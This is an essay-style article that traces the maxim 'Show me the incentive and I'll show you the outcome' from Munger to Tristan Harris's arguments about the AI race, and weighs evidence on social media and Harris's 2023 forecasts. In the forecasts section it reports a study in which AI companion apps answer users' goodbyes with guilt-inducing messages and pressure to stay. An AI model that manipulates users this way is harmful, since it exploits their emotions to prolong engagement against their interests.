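# Tristan Harris's use of the maxim "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome" about AI

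## Munger's maxim and where it comes from

"Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome" is a saying that writers on investing and technology usually credit to Charlie Munger (1924–2023), an American lawyer turned investor. Munger was vice chair of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, from 1978 until his death, and was also known for speaking about why intelligent people make bad decisions. An incentive here is a reward or penalty that a person or company can expect for acting in a certain way, such as a commission, a promotion, a fine or a prison sentence. Taken literally, the maxim means that anyone who knows what people stand to gain or lose can predict what they will do and what will result.

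Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist. He, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that has pressed for ethics in consumer technology since 2018. Many people first saw him in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Harris applies Munger's maxim to artificial intelligence, arguing that competition and commercial reward, more than the intentions of company leaders, will determine what AI does to society. Munger's name lends that argument some authority.

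### The wording

The natural place to look for the maxim is "The Psychology of Human Misjudgment", the talk in which Munger set out his views on incentives at length. *Charlie Munger on the Psychology of Human Misjudgment* (1995) is Whitney Tilson's transcription of the speech Munger gave at Harvard, which Tilson dates to about June 1995. Munger later rewrote the talk at much greater length for *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, the collection of his talks that Peter Kaufman compiled in 2005. He puts incentives first among the causes of misjudgment in both versions, listing 24 causes in the speech and 25 in the rewrite.

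The maxim appears in neither the speech nor the rewrite's chapter on incentives. The closest line in that chapter is Munger's advice, in *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, never to "think about something else when you should be thinking about" the power of incentives. He warns against overlooking incentives but does not say how far ahead someone who pays attention to them can predict.

A predictive version appears in 2010 in *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis's book on the financial crisis, which reports Munger's view that to predict behaviour "you only had to look at their incentives". Lewis then tells two of Munger's stories and quotes him in words that match the 1995 transcript almost exactly, so the speech is very probably his source. But the transcript has no counterpart to the sentence about prediction, which looks like Lewis's own summary. The maxim could easily have developed from that sentence,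 but there is no evidence that it did.

The earliest attribution of the maxim to Munger found so far is in a blog post, The Reformed Broker's *Show me the incentives and I will show you the outcome*. The writer, a veteran of the brokerage business, uses the plural "incentives" and gives no source for the quotation. The post is undated but was probably written in 2018 or early 2019, because it discusses commissions that a JPMorgan broker charged in 2017 and has a lower serial number than an entry of 5 May 2019 on the same blog. It ends with a second Munger quotation, about having underestimated the power of incentives all his life, which does appear in the 1995 transcript. By January 2021, a podcast for investors was using material from the Harvard speech to explain what Munger meant by the maxim, although he never said it in that speech.

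Munger may still have said it, since he spoke in public for decades. The *Almanack* contains ten other talks, and the compilation *The Best of Charlie Munger* includes notes from the 2001 to 2011 annual meetings of Wesco Financial, which he chaired. The sentence could be in any of these or in an interview. But no first-hand source has turned up, so "attributed to Munger" is the accurate label for now. Whether the maxim fairly summarizes his views is a separate question, best judged from the cases he discussed.

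### Federal Express and Xerox

One of Munger's favourite examples was Federal Express. Every night the company had to move all its packages between aircraft at a single central airport, and it could not get the night crew to work fast enough. Managers tried moral suasion and, by Munger's account, everything else in the world. Then somebody noticed that the company was paying the crew by the hour, so workers earned more on a slow night than on a quick one. When the company began paying by the shift and letting everyone go home once the planes were ready, the delays stopped. The same workers who had not responded to appeals to their character responded to a change in how they were paid.

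Joe Wilson, who was then in government, went back to Xerox to find out why a new machine was selling badly against an older and worse one. He discovered that the commission scheme gave salesmen a large reward for pushing the worse machine. Munger distrusted commissions to the end of his life. The Reformed Broker's *Charlie Munger on Commission-Based Brokers and Bankers* (2019) reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Munger, at 95, said that what a salesman with a family to support will do on commission "is just awful". But he did not think the remedy was obvious. In the 2005 chapter he grants that a sales force living purely on commission, though harder to keep honest, may well sell more per dollar the employer spends.

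Munger tells both stories as anecdotes, without dates or figures. In each, people saw the outcome first and found the incentive afterwards, which reverses the order in the maxim. Federal Express had a failing night shift for some time before anyone thought about hourly pay, and Wilson had to go back to Xerox to learn what his own company was rewarding. The stories are good evidence that incentives can explain a puzzling result and that changing them can fix it. Predicting a result from incentives is harder, and neither story has an example of it.

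They also concern one company, one task and a manager with the power to rewrite the pay rule. Where the designer of a reward has less control, people find ways to collect it without doing what the designer wanted. The Reformed Broker cites an example from colonial Vietnam, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail, so people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Munger thought such gaming so common that he called anti-gaming features a necessary part of almost all system design, and he urged designers to dread rewarding anything easy to fake. For the maxim to hold in such cases, "the incentive" has to mean what the system actually rewards, which its designers may not have noticed.

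### Incentive-caused bias

The third of Munger's well-known cases matters more than the other two for any argument about well-meaning leaders, since the night crew and the salesmen may have known what they were doing. A surgeon in Lincoln, Nebraska, sent "bushel baskets full" of normal gall bladders to the pathology laboratory of the city's leading hospital. The hospital removed him from its staff, about five years late in the 1995 telling and "many years" late in the 2005 one. Munger asked a family friend, one of the doctors who took part in the removal, whether the surgeon had seen the operations as a way to make a high living by fraud. The friend said not at all, and explained that the surgeon believed the gall bladder was the source of all medical evil and that a surgeon who loved his patients could not get it out fast enough.

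Munger calls this incentive-caused bias. To get a reward, a person whose upbringing has made him "a pretty decent fellow" drifts into conduct he would otherwise condemn, and he finds reasons to think it is right. He still means well. The surgeon still wanted to help his patients, but the money changed his idea of what would help them. If a colleague had asked whether he meant well, he could truthfully have said yes, but his answer would not have shown whether the patient needed surgery.

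The case is weak evidence that the fees caused the surgeon's belief. Munger has only a friend's opinion of another man's mind, and the friend may have had the order of events wrong. A surgeon could pick up an odd theory of disease in training, hold it out of vanity or stubbornness, and happen to profit from it. Munger's own list of tendencies includes both excessive self-regard and a reluctance to give up conclusions already reached, and nothing in the story separates their effects from that of the fees.

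Munger nonetheless held that the surgeon's drift exists, to a lesser degree, "in every profession and in every human being". He said that every management consultant's report he had seen ended by recommending more management consulting. In the Harvard speech, he revised George Bernard Shaw's line that every profession is a conspiracy against the laity, saying that the tendency is mostly subconscious and that advisers who tell clients what is good for the adviser do not notice they are doing anything wrong. He added that many of the worst offenders were people one would be glad to have marry into the family.

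Because the biased person is sincere, appeals to conscience will mostly fail, so Munger preferred measures that make bad conduct difficult or unprofitable. He admired the cash register, which stopped shop assistants from stealing, and called it "a great moral instrument". He approved of the United States government making it a felony for its officials to sign defence contracts that paid the contractor's costs plus a percentage of those costs, so every extra dollar of waste raised the profit. He thought prison had done far more than modest fines to reduce price fixing among American companies.

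Munger also put more of the blame on the people who set incentives than on those who respond to them. His example was Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, which lost billions of dollars on construction loans that gave hotel developers about 95 percent of a project's value. Westinghouse based its provision for bad debts on the safer loans it had made in the past, so each new loan showed a handsome profit at the start and made the lending officers look good. Munger thought the lending officer was less to blame than the accountants and senior managers who had built a system almost certain to corrupt his judgment.

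In the 2005 chapter, Munger includes competition among the cures. Owners in a free market keep the difference between their prices and their costs, so they have a strong reason to eliminate waste, and Munger credits much of capitalism's success to this. The passage doesn't contradict Harris, who quotes Munger against competitive markets, because Munger is writing about waste that the owner pays for. Owners don't have the same reason to prevent harm that falls on other people.

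### Skinner and the man with a hammer

In the same chapter, Munger warns against making too much of incentives, citing B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who trained rats and pigeons with food. Munger thought the experiments were superb. They showed that animals repeat whatever earns a reward, that prompt rewards work better than delayed ones, and that a habit lasts longest when the rewards arrive at random. But Skinner went on to claim that incentives could create a human utopia, and he hardly recognized that the rest of psychology had power too. Munger says Skinner lost most of his personal reputation by overclaiming. He calls this error the man-with-a-hammer tendency, after the folk saying that to a man with only a hammer, every problem looks like a nail.

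In his Harvard speech, Munger explains why clever people come to see one cause everywhere, and incentive-caused bias is part of his explanation. A theorist's professional standing depends on the theory he knows. He also likes his own ideas and has defended them in public, and four or five such tendencies together produce the error. The warning applies to enthusiasts for incentives too. In The Reformed Broker, a writer says that nothing in his industry has ever contradicted the maxim, and he uses it to account for the success of capitalism, the failure of communism and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. This is close to what Munger objected to in Skinner.

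Munger had a good counterexample to the maxim in gambling. Skinner believed that random rewards explained why people gamble compulsively, and Munger agreed that they explain a great deal of it. Yet a lottery that assigns numbers to its players does poorly, while one that lets them choose their own does very well. Choosing a number doesn't improve the odds, so the incentive, as an outsider would calculate it, is the same in both lotteries. The outcomes differ because people trust a number more once they have committed to it.

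The downfall of John Gutfreund, who ran the investment bank Salomon, is harder to classify. Gutfreund learned that a trader had lied to the government, and he neither dismissed the man nor reported him. Salomon's general counsel, Donald Feuerstein, told him at least twice that morality and prudence required a report, then let the matter drop. Both men lost their careers. Munger thought Feuerstein should have appealed to Gutfreund's interest by telling him that he was likely to ruin his life and disgrace his family. Munger was sure this would have worked. But Gutfreund had that incentive all along, and an observer who knew the stakes would have expected him to report. Munger attributed his failure to do so to sympathy for a man standing in front of him, the wish to return loyalty, and the fact that the trader's small group had made Salomon well over a billion dollars. The last of these is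 also an incentive. The maxim can therefore explain the case after the fact, provided one knows which reward Gutfreund had in view, but no one could have worked that out from the stakes alone.

Near the end of the speech, Munger told his audience to look in life for "the combination", meaning several tendencies pushing the same way together. His example was the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which had to pass an evacuation test before it could sell a new airliner. The company ran the test in a dark hangar with elderly volunteers and a concrete floor 25 feet below the doors. About twenty people were badly hurt in the morning. The company repeated the test that afternoon and hurt about twenty more, leaving one permanently paralysed. Munger said the money at stake was part of the cause, along with deference to the authorities who had demanded realism and commitment to a plan already made.

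Munger came closest to stating a law of incentives when he discussed company boards. He said directors correct a bad chief executive only when things get so bad that the directors themselves start to look foolish or face legal liability. He called this "Munger's rule" and acknowledged occasional exceptions.

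## How Tristan Harris applies the maxim to AI

Harris's best-known statement on AI is "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk that he and Aza Raskin gave on 9 March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that companies were racing to release AI to the public and that no company could stop the race alone. Harris now uses Munger's maxim to make the same argument, but neither Munger nor the maxim appears in The Singju Post's transcript of the talk or in the written summary that accompanies the podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

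The transcript ends where Harris invites questions, and he could have used the saying in an answer. He may also have used it at the other presentations he and Raskin gave, in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and later in 2023 at Summit at Sea and in Aspen.

In The Singju Post (2026) transcript of his interview on the podcast *Making Sense*, dated 10 April 2026, Harris recalls that the 2023 talk tried to show that people could predict the future AI would bring by looking at incentives. He then quotes Munger. He doesn't say that he quoted Munger in 2023, but a listener could easily think he did.

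### Where he quotes Munger

Harris's earliest firmly dated use of the maxim about AI is in a guest essay that *The Economist* published on 29 May 2024. The essay, *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* (Harris, 2024), contrasts the maxim with the cheerful slogans of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, then applies the same reasoning to AI. He may well have used the maxim earlier, since he had been making the case about social media for a decade.

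The maxim also appears in recordings of *Your Undivided Attention*, the Center's podcast, though their dates are unclear. In *The death of consensus reality*, Belshaw quotes a passage that pairs Munger's line with the podcast's own version, which is that anyone who can name the race people are in can name the result, or "The race is the result." This version changes the meaning, because a race has no manager who can change its incentives the way the manager of Munger's Federal Express night crew could rewrite the pay rule. In StationLM's *Your Undivided Attention*, a machine-generated summary of an episode, Harris applies the maxim to companies that want market dominance, users and training data, and says they will take as many shortcuts as they can.

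StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* lists the maxim among the quotations from an interview of 27 November 2025. In the *Making Sense* interview of April 2026, Harris introduced it as a quote that people hear in every one of his interviews. He gives no source for it there or in the essay.

### The argument

Harris has never set the argument out as a list of premises, but his talks and interviews support this reconstruction:

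1. Companies that develop a powerful technology gain money, users and influence by releasing it sooner than their rivals.
2. A company that holds back on its own loses these things to a rival, and the technology reaches the public anyway.
3. Companies therefore behave in much the same way whether or not their leaders would prefer to be careful.
4. Anyone who wants to know what AI will do to society should therefore study what the race rewards, and give little weight to what leaders promise.

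The first half comes from what Harris and Raskin called three rules of technology: whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if the competitors don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. Raskin illustrated the first rule with the right to privacy, which American law did not protect until mass-produced cameras came onto the market and the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to invent it. The other two rules describe what Harris calls a race dynamic, in which each competitor speeds up or takes less care because it expects to lose if others do so first.

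Harris uses social media as his precedent. The platforms promised to connect friends, give people a voice and help small businesses find customers, and Harris told the audience that all of this was true. But advertisers were paying for engagement, the time and attention that users give a product, so every platform tuned its recommendation software to get more of it than its rivals. Harris blames this competition for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization and the breakdown of democracy, though several of these causal claims are contested. He added that "no one intended those things to happen". The engineers had only chosen a target that seemed innocuous. The lack of intent matters more to his argument than the number of harms, because if bad people had caused the harm, better people could have prevented it.

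Harris gives a first-hand example in his *Diary of a CEO* interview (The Singju Post, 2025). Before he worked at Google, he founded Apture, which made a small tool that helped readers find background to a news story without leaving the page. He thought he was helping the world, but the publishers who used the tool cared only whether it kept people on their sites for longer. He watched the same thing happen to friends who had started Instagram so that people could share small moments, such as a bike ride to a bakery.

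The 2023 talk used Snapchat as its AI example. Snapchat had just added ChatGPT to its app, which is popular with teenagers. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old and told the chatbot about a romantic trip with someone 18 years older, and it responded with encouragement and advice. Harris said Snapchat had released the feature because it expected to lose to companies that would release one if it didn't. He did not accuse it of wanting to endanger children. The screenshots of the chat are good evidence that the product was unsafe, but they don't show why Snapchat released it, and Harris offered no evidence from inside the company.

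Anthropic is a better example for his argument, because he grants that the company means well. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript of an interview on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, dated 2 April 2026, he says Anthropic wants to be the safety-minded AI company. But he argues that if it released weaker models than its competitors, or released them later, it would lose users, investors and its influence on government policy. Its commitment to safety would then only have removed it from the race. This prediction depends on how much a careful company would really lose.

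Harris states the conclusion about promises least directly. He comes closest in the *Economist* essay, where he says that AI executives routinely profess openness to regulation and then pay for intense lobbying against it. On *Making Sense* he also cites someone who coaches senior executives at a large AI company. According to the coach, these executives agree about the danger and ask what they could possibly do about it. If that is right, their sincerity makes little difference, much as it did for Munger's surgeon. Harris is harder on people in the industry who say they aren't worried. He thinks some of them are lying and are building bunkers. To explain those whose business is selling optimism, he borrows the novelist Upton Sinclair's line that it is hard to get people to question something when their salary depends on not seeing it.

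### The possible and the probable

Harris often says that people judge a technology by what is possible with it when they should ask what is probable. AI could help to cure cancer or write better software, just as social media could connect friends. Which uses spread and what harms they bring depend on what companies gain from each. He traces this distinction to 2013, when he wrote a slide presentation at Google called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". It spread through the company and led to his job as a design ethicist. He says in the *Diary of a CEO* transcript that even then he could see that maximizing attention would produce a more addicted, lonely and polarized society, because each of those outcomes counts as success by that measure.

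Harris predicts what people will do with AI, but he and Raskin did not claim to know how capable it would become. Much of the 2023 talk is about how badly experts forecast AI's capabilities. Raskin described a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to solve 52 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems within four years, but it passed 50 percent in less than a year.

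Harris's most detailed prediction from the maxim is about jobs. On *Making Sense* he asks how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could repay their investors and lenders. He says subscriptions at $20 a month would not be enough even if everybody paid, and neither would advertising. That leaves the money employers spend on workers, a market he puts at $50 trillion. He concludes that the companies must be trying to replace human labour, whatever politicians say about making workers more productive. This is reasoning by elimination, and Harris gives no revenue figures for the options he rules out. Even if he is right about them, investors sometimes lose their money. We could predict from the incentive what the companies will attempt, but their success would depend on the technology, the customers and the law.

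He applies the same method to governments, using an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called "The Intelligence Curse". In some countries that discover oil or diamonds, the state can live off the resource, so it has less reason to invest in its people or listen to them. Economists call this the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect wherever machines produce most economic growth. Harris says this is why he can "say confidently" that the world is heading for what he calls an anti-human future. In the same passage, however, he mentions Norway, which put its oil money into a fund for the whole population. Norway avoided the curse, so the incentive alone did not determine the outcome there.

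In a single answer, Harris makes two different claims about how much the maxim can predict. He says that literally everything he and his colleagues predicted about social media happened, and a moment later that they could not foresee all of it but knew the direction. The claim about direction is easier to defend, and it fits better with his remark in 2023 that the people at YouTube, who worked with the incentive every day, had not known their recommendations would lead viewers into "rabbit holes".

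### What he counts as an incentive

In the *Economist* essay, the incentive is mainly the commercial pressure to be first to market and dominate it. The later interviews add rivalry between the United States and China, the fear of being dominated, and ego.

Harris says the fear comes from a belief that the race has only one winner. Leaders think whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work a person can) will be able to dominate business, science and war. Lost jobs, higher energy prices and stolen intellectual property seem minor to them by comparison. In the *Diary of a CEO* interview, he said each leader fears that a rival with worse values will get there first and leave him "forever a slave to their future". Harris bases this on private conversations with people near the top of the industry, which outsiders can't check.

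His account of ego is more speculative. Everyone loses in a nuclear war, and each side knows that the other knows this, which gives them some reason to trust each other. Harris thinks AI is different because some of the people building it may find some consolation in the worst case. If AI replaced humanity, the winner would at least have created humanity's successor, and "the end of the world has your logo on it". He suggests that some leaders have subconsciously accepted this, but his main evidence is a remark he attributes to Elon Musk, that Musk would rather be around to see it happen than not, which is a thin basis for a claim about several people's subconscious minds.

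Adding these motives is probably more realistic, but it makes the maxim less useful for prediction. Outsiders can find out about market share and investment in advance, but they mostly learn about fear and vanity from what people later do. By then, almost any decision will fit one motive or another, as it did with John Gutfreund at Salomon.

### Why he says this is not fatalism

Harris rejects the idea that the outcome is inevitable and considers that belief one of the causes of the race. A leader who thinks somebody will build a dangerous system anyway can build it without guilt, because his own choice seems to change nothing. If every leader reasons this way, the system gets built. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he says that looking clearly at the risks is the opposite of doom, because people can then ask what they want to steer towards.

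This is consistent with the maxim, which ties the outcome to the incentive but doesn't imply that the incentive is fixed. Harris's favourite precedent is nuclear weapons. He told the 2023 audience that people in 1944 would have expected either the end of the world or a bomb in every country, but that only nine countries have one. He also often cites the Indus Waters Treaty, which he says India and Pakistan agreed during a shooting war in the 1960s. They signed it in 1960, before the 1965 war. It survived that war and others until India suspended it in 2025, so it is still a fair example of rivals cooperating on something both need.

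### Changing the incentives

The remedy Harris has proposed most consistently is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes. In 2023 Raskin compared it to a parent paying for what a child breaks in a supermarket. He wanted it to cover leaked models, and a model that Meta meant only for researchers had just leaked. In the *Economist* essay, Harris says companies will take safety more seriously only when they face meaningful financial losses. By 2026 he was also asking for laws that treat AI as a product and not as a legal person, after a chatbot company sued over a teenager's suicide argued that users have a right to hear what its chatbot says.

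Liability would directly change the commercial incentive but do much less about the fear of being dominated. A court in California can't fine a Chinese competitor, and a leader who expects the winner to own the world economy may consider damages worth paying. To address that fear, Harris wants negotiated limits that bind all the competitors at once, so that nobody loses by holding back. In 2023 he and Raskin asked for a slower public release of large language models, with research continuing, and said developers should have to show that a system was safe before releasing it. In April 2026 he called for an international ban, with jail sentences, on letting an AI system improve itself repeatedly without human involvement.

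Harris has two replies to the objection that limits on AI would let China win. The first is that the United States won the race to build social media and harmed itself by doing so, so what matters is who governs a technology best. The second, from 2023, is that Chinese developers were following American releases closely, so slower American releases would slow them too. The second reply depended on the United States being well ahead. The first doesn't depend on that, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a small lead in AI could decide a war.

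Harris sees public pressure as the way to get the laws and treaties adopted. He says that people at AI companies told him in 2023 to get governments to act, and that officials in Washington told him they couldn't until the public demanded it. He promotes *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which he appears, as a way to make everyone aware that everyone else is worried too. The Center for Humane Technology's web page for people who have seen the film, also titled *The AI Doc*, directs them to a campaign called the Human Movement and to seven principles with proposed laws and design standards. The Center lists its policy work under the title "Shifting Incentives".

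In autumn 2026, Harris emphasised pressure even more. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), published on 15 September, he said that new evidence and test results had frightened the chief executives and their scientists. He thought the public and Congress could push these men, who hate losing to each other, to work together, and that other countries could push the United States and China to do the same. On 8 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race will change once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. If he was right in April that some leaders have already accepted that everyone may lose, that fear will have to come from people outside the companies.

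## Whether incentives predict outcomes

The maxim can be read as a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that the incentive makes the outcome nearly certain, so anyone who knows what earns a company money can predict what will happen. The weak claim is that the outcome is more likely with the incentive than without it. A single clear case where the incentive was present and the outcome didn't follow counts heavily against the strong claim, but the weak claim can be true despite many such cases. Testing the weak claim requires comparing cases with the incentive to cases without it.

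Harris moves between the two claims. In The Singju Post's April 2026 transcript, he says that the incentive "would obviously produce" the harms of social media, shortly before claiming only to have known the direction. Five months earlier, in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he said more modestly that people who know the incentives can know "something about the future". The weak claim is enough to justify worry, and probably regulation. But Harris also wants people to give little weight to AI leaders' promises, which is justified only if the incentive is strong enough to override most other influences.

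### The social media precedent

Harris argues that advertising revenue leads social media platforms to build feeds that hold attention, and that those feeds make people more polarized, anxious and lonely. There is good evidence that the feeds hold attention, but the evidence about their effects on people is much more mixed.

Some of the largest experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feed, in which software selects and orders the posts, with one that put the newest posts first. The study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the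 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, as Harris would expect. But their hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) did not change significantly, and neither did their other main political attitudes. They also saw more untrustworthy content than the engagement-driven feed had shown them.

Switching an algorithm off may reveal little about how it affected people when they first used it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative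 direction. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) Switching it off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. The 2020 results therefore don't rule out earlier effects. But neither switch changed affective polarization or well-being, and nobody could have predicted the rightward shift from the fact that X sells advertising.

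Other researchers have changed the mix of posts within the feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week, after three days without changes. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices. Moving these posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them cooled those feelings by 2.48 degrees. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the American trend in feelings towards the other party.

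This is the best experimental support for Harris's view that what a feed promotes can polarize people. But the experiment fits poorly with the strong claim, because showing people fewer hostile posts did not significantly reduce the time they spent on X or how often they reposted. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that both parties' supporters might value, and one added reliable news. On average, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. Active time fell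 by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Well-being did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and experiments of this kind cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once.

If these results hold at full scale, a company that makes its money from engagement could run a somewhat less divisive feed at little cost. The same incentive would then be compatible with more than one outcome, which counts against the strong claim. The weak claim holds up better, because a company that earns nothing extra from a less divisive feed has little reason to look for one.

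Harris also blames social media for "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime". Researchers disagree. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That is a correlation across all kinds of screen use, so it could hide serious harm to a minority. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) has better evidence of cause, because Facebook reached American colleges at different times and the study could compare colleges with and without it. It found that Facebook's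 arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But those students were mostly adults, and the Facebook of 2004 to 2006 was very different from today's social media. A modest average harm seems likely to fit this evidence better than Harris's claim about a whole generation.

The courts have not settled the question either. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to limit children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and restrict "like" counts. The settlement came about a week into the trial, before a verdict, so the jury did not decide whether the platforms caused the harm.

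Justin Rosenstein, who helped create the "like" button at Facebook, welcomed the last of these. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026), he says that he meant the button to connect friends, but that it became a way to capture attention because addiction is more profitable than connection. His conclusion, "you get what you incentivize", is nearly Munger's maxim. His insider account is good evidence of what the engineers intended, but weaker evidence that incentives predict outcomes, because he is explaining an outcome he already knows.

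### Three forecasts from 2023

Harris and Raskin made several forecasts in "The A.I. Dilemma" that are now old enough to check. Those based on what companies stand to gain test the maxim, while any based on what AI will be able to do mainly test their view of the technology.

In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris traces the "race to intimacy" to an incentive, arguing that companies paid for engagement will compete for "an intimate spot in your life". Raskin adds that whichever chatbot gets the primary relationship wins. Harris's example is Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend.

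Such products did spread. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that in more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with guilt-inducing messages, teasing hooks or other pressure to stay. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One app, designed for well-being, used none of these tactics, so the technology alone doesn't explain them.

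The forecast was right about direction but overstated how central intimacy would be. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and elsewhere, found that only about 2 percent of messages on consumer accounts concerned relationships and personal reflection. This figure probably understates emotional attachment, since people can become attached to a chatbot while asking it for help with homework. Still, most people were using ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, for other things. Harris himself said in The Diary Of A CEO interview that the companies "are not racing to provide a chatbot to users" and that their real aim is to automate human work.

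Harris and Raskin forecast that 2024 would be "the last human election." They meant that in later elections people would still stand for office, but the side with more computing power would win. They expected AI to write and test messages across the whole population, and bots to spend years building relationships with voters to persuade them. The first American presidential election that can test the forecast is therefore in 2028.

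The 2024 elections at least showed little sign that things were heading that way. Stockwell and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, found no evidence that AI-generated content had measurably changed the American result, though they had little data on how such content affects voters. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

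Later experiments give the forecast more support. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Conversations in favour of Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually achieve. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Even if the forecast proved wrong, that would be little evidence about the maxim, because campaigns have always had an incentive to persuade voters and the forecast's new claim was about the machine's ability to do it.

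In the third forecast, Raskin described software that could copy a voice from three seconds of audio and said that 2023 was the year "all content-based verification breaks", meaning that nobody would be able to confirm a person's identity from a voice or video. That did not happen in 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still complaining that some banks accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, although he thought AI had defeated most such checks. The danger was real, and Harris has since described a friend's mother receiving a call in which a copy of her daughter's voice said that someone was holding her hostage. Raskin correctly predicted where the technology was going but overestimated how quickly institutions would have to abandon the old checks. This forecast, too, was based on what the technology could do rather than on incentives, since fraudsters wanted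 to impersonate people long before they had the software.

Only the forecast about intimacy really tests the maxim, and one partly correct forecast with no deadline is little evidence. Harris has both overestimated and underestimated AI capabilities. He says that at a conference in about 2015 he was frustrated by people who worried about advanced AI, because social media seemed to him the real runaway system, and that he turned out to be "really wrong". He had misjudged how fast the technology would improve, which he could not have predicted from incentives.

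### A fine that made parents later

Sometimes an incentive changes behaviour in the opposite direction from the one its designer expects. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind if parents came late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and used the other four as controls. The fine was 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The researchers removed it after 12 weeks and counted late arrivals for another four.

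Late arrivals at the fined centres averaged 8.0 a week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 after it ended. At the control centres the averages were 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3. The fine roughly doubled lateness, and abolishing it did not return lateness to its earlier level.

Gneezy and Rustichini mainly argue that parents learned something from the fine. The contract had never specified a penalty for coming late, so parents had reason to fear something worse than a small charge if they did it too often. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that it was the worst they would face. Another possibility is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher and now felt they were buying a service.

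Gneezy and Rustichini got a similar result when they repeated the study at ten centres (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended, and the increase was largest among families who had already often been late. But Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues did not find the effect when they described the situation to people in an online survey (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*). Their respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine. This is a reason not to assume that the result holds everywhere, but the survey measured people's predictions of their own behaviour, while the Haifa studies recorded what parents did. The difference may even show how predicting from an incentive can go wrong, since the respondents made the same forecast that most people would make from the fine.

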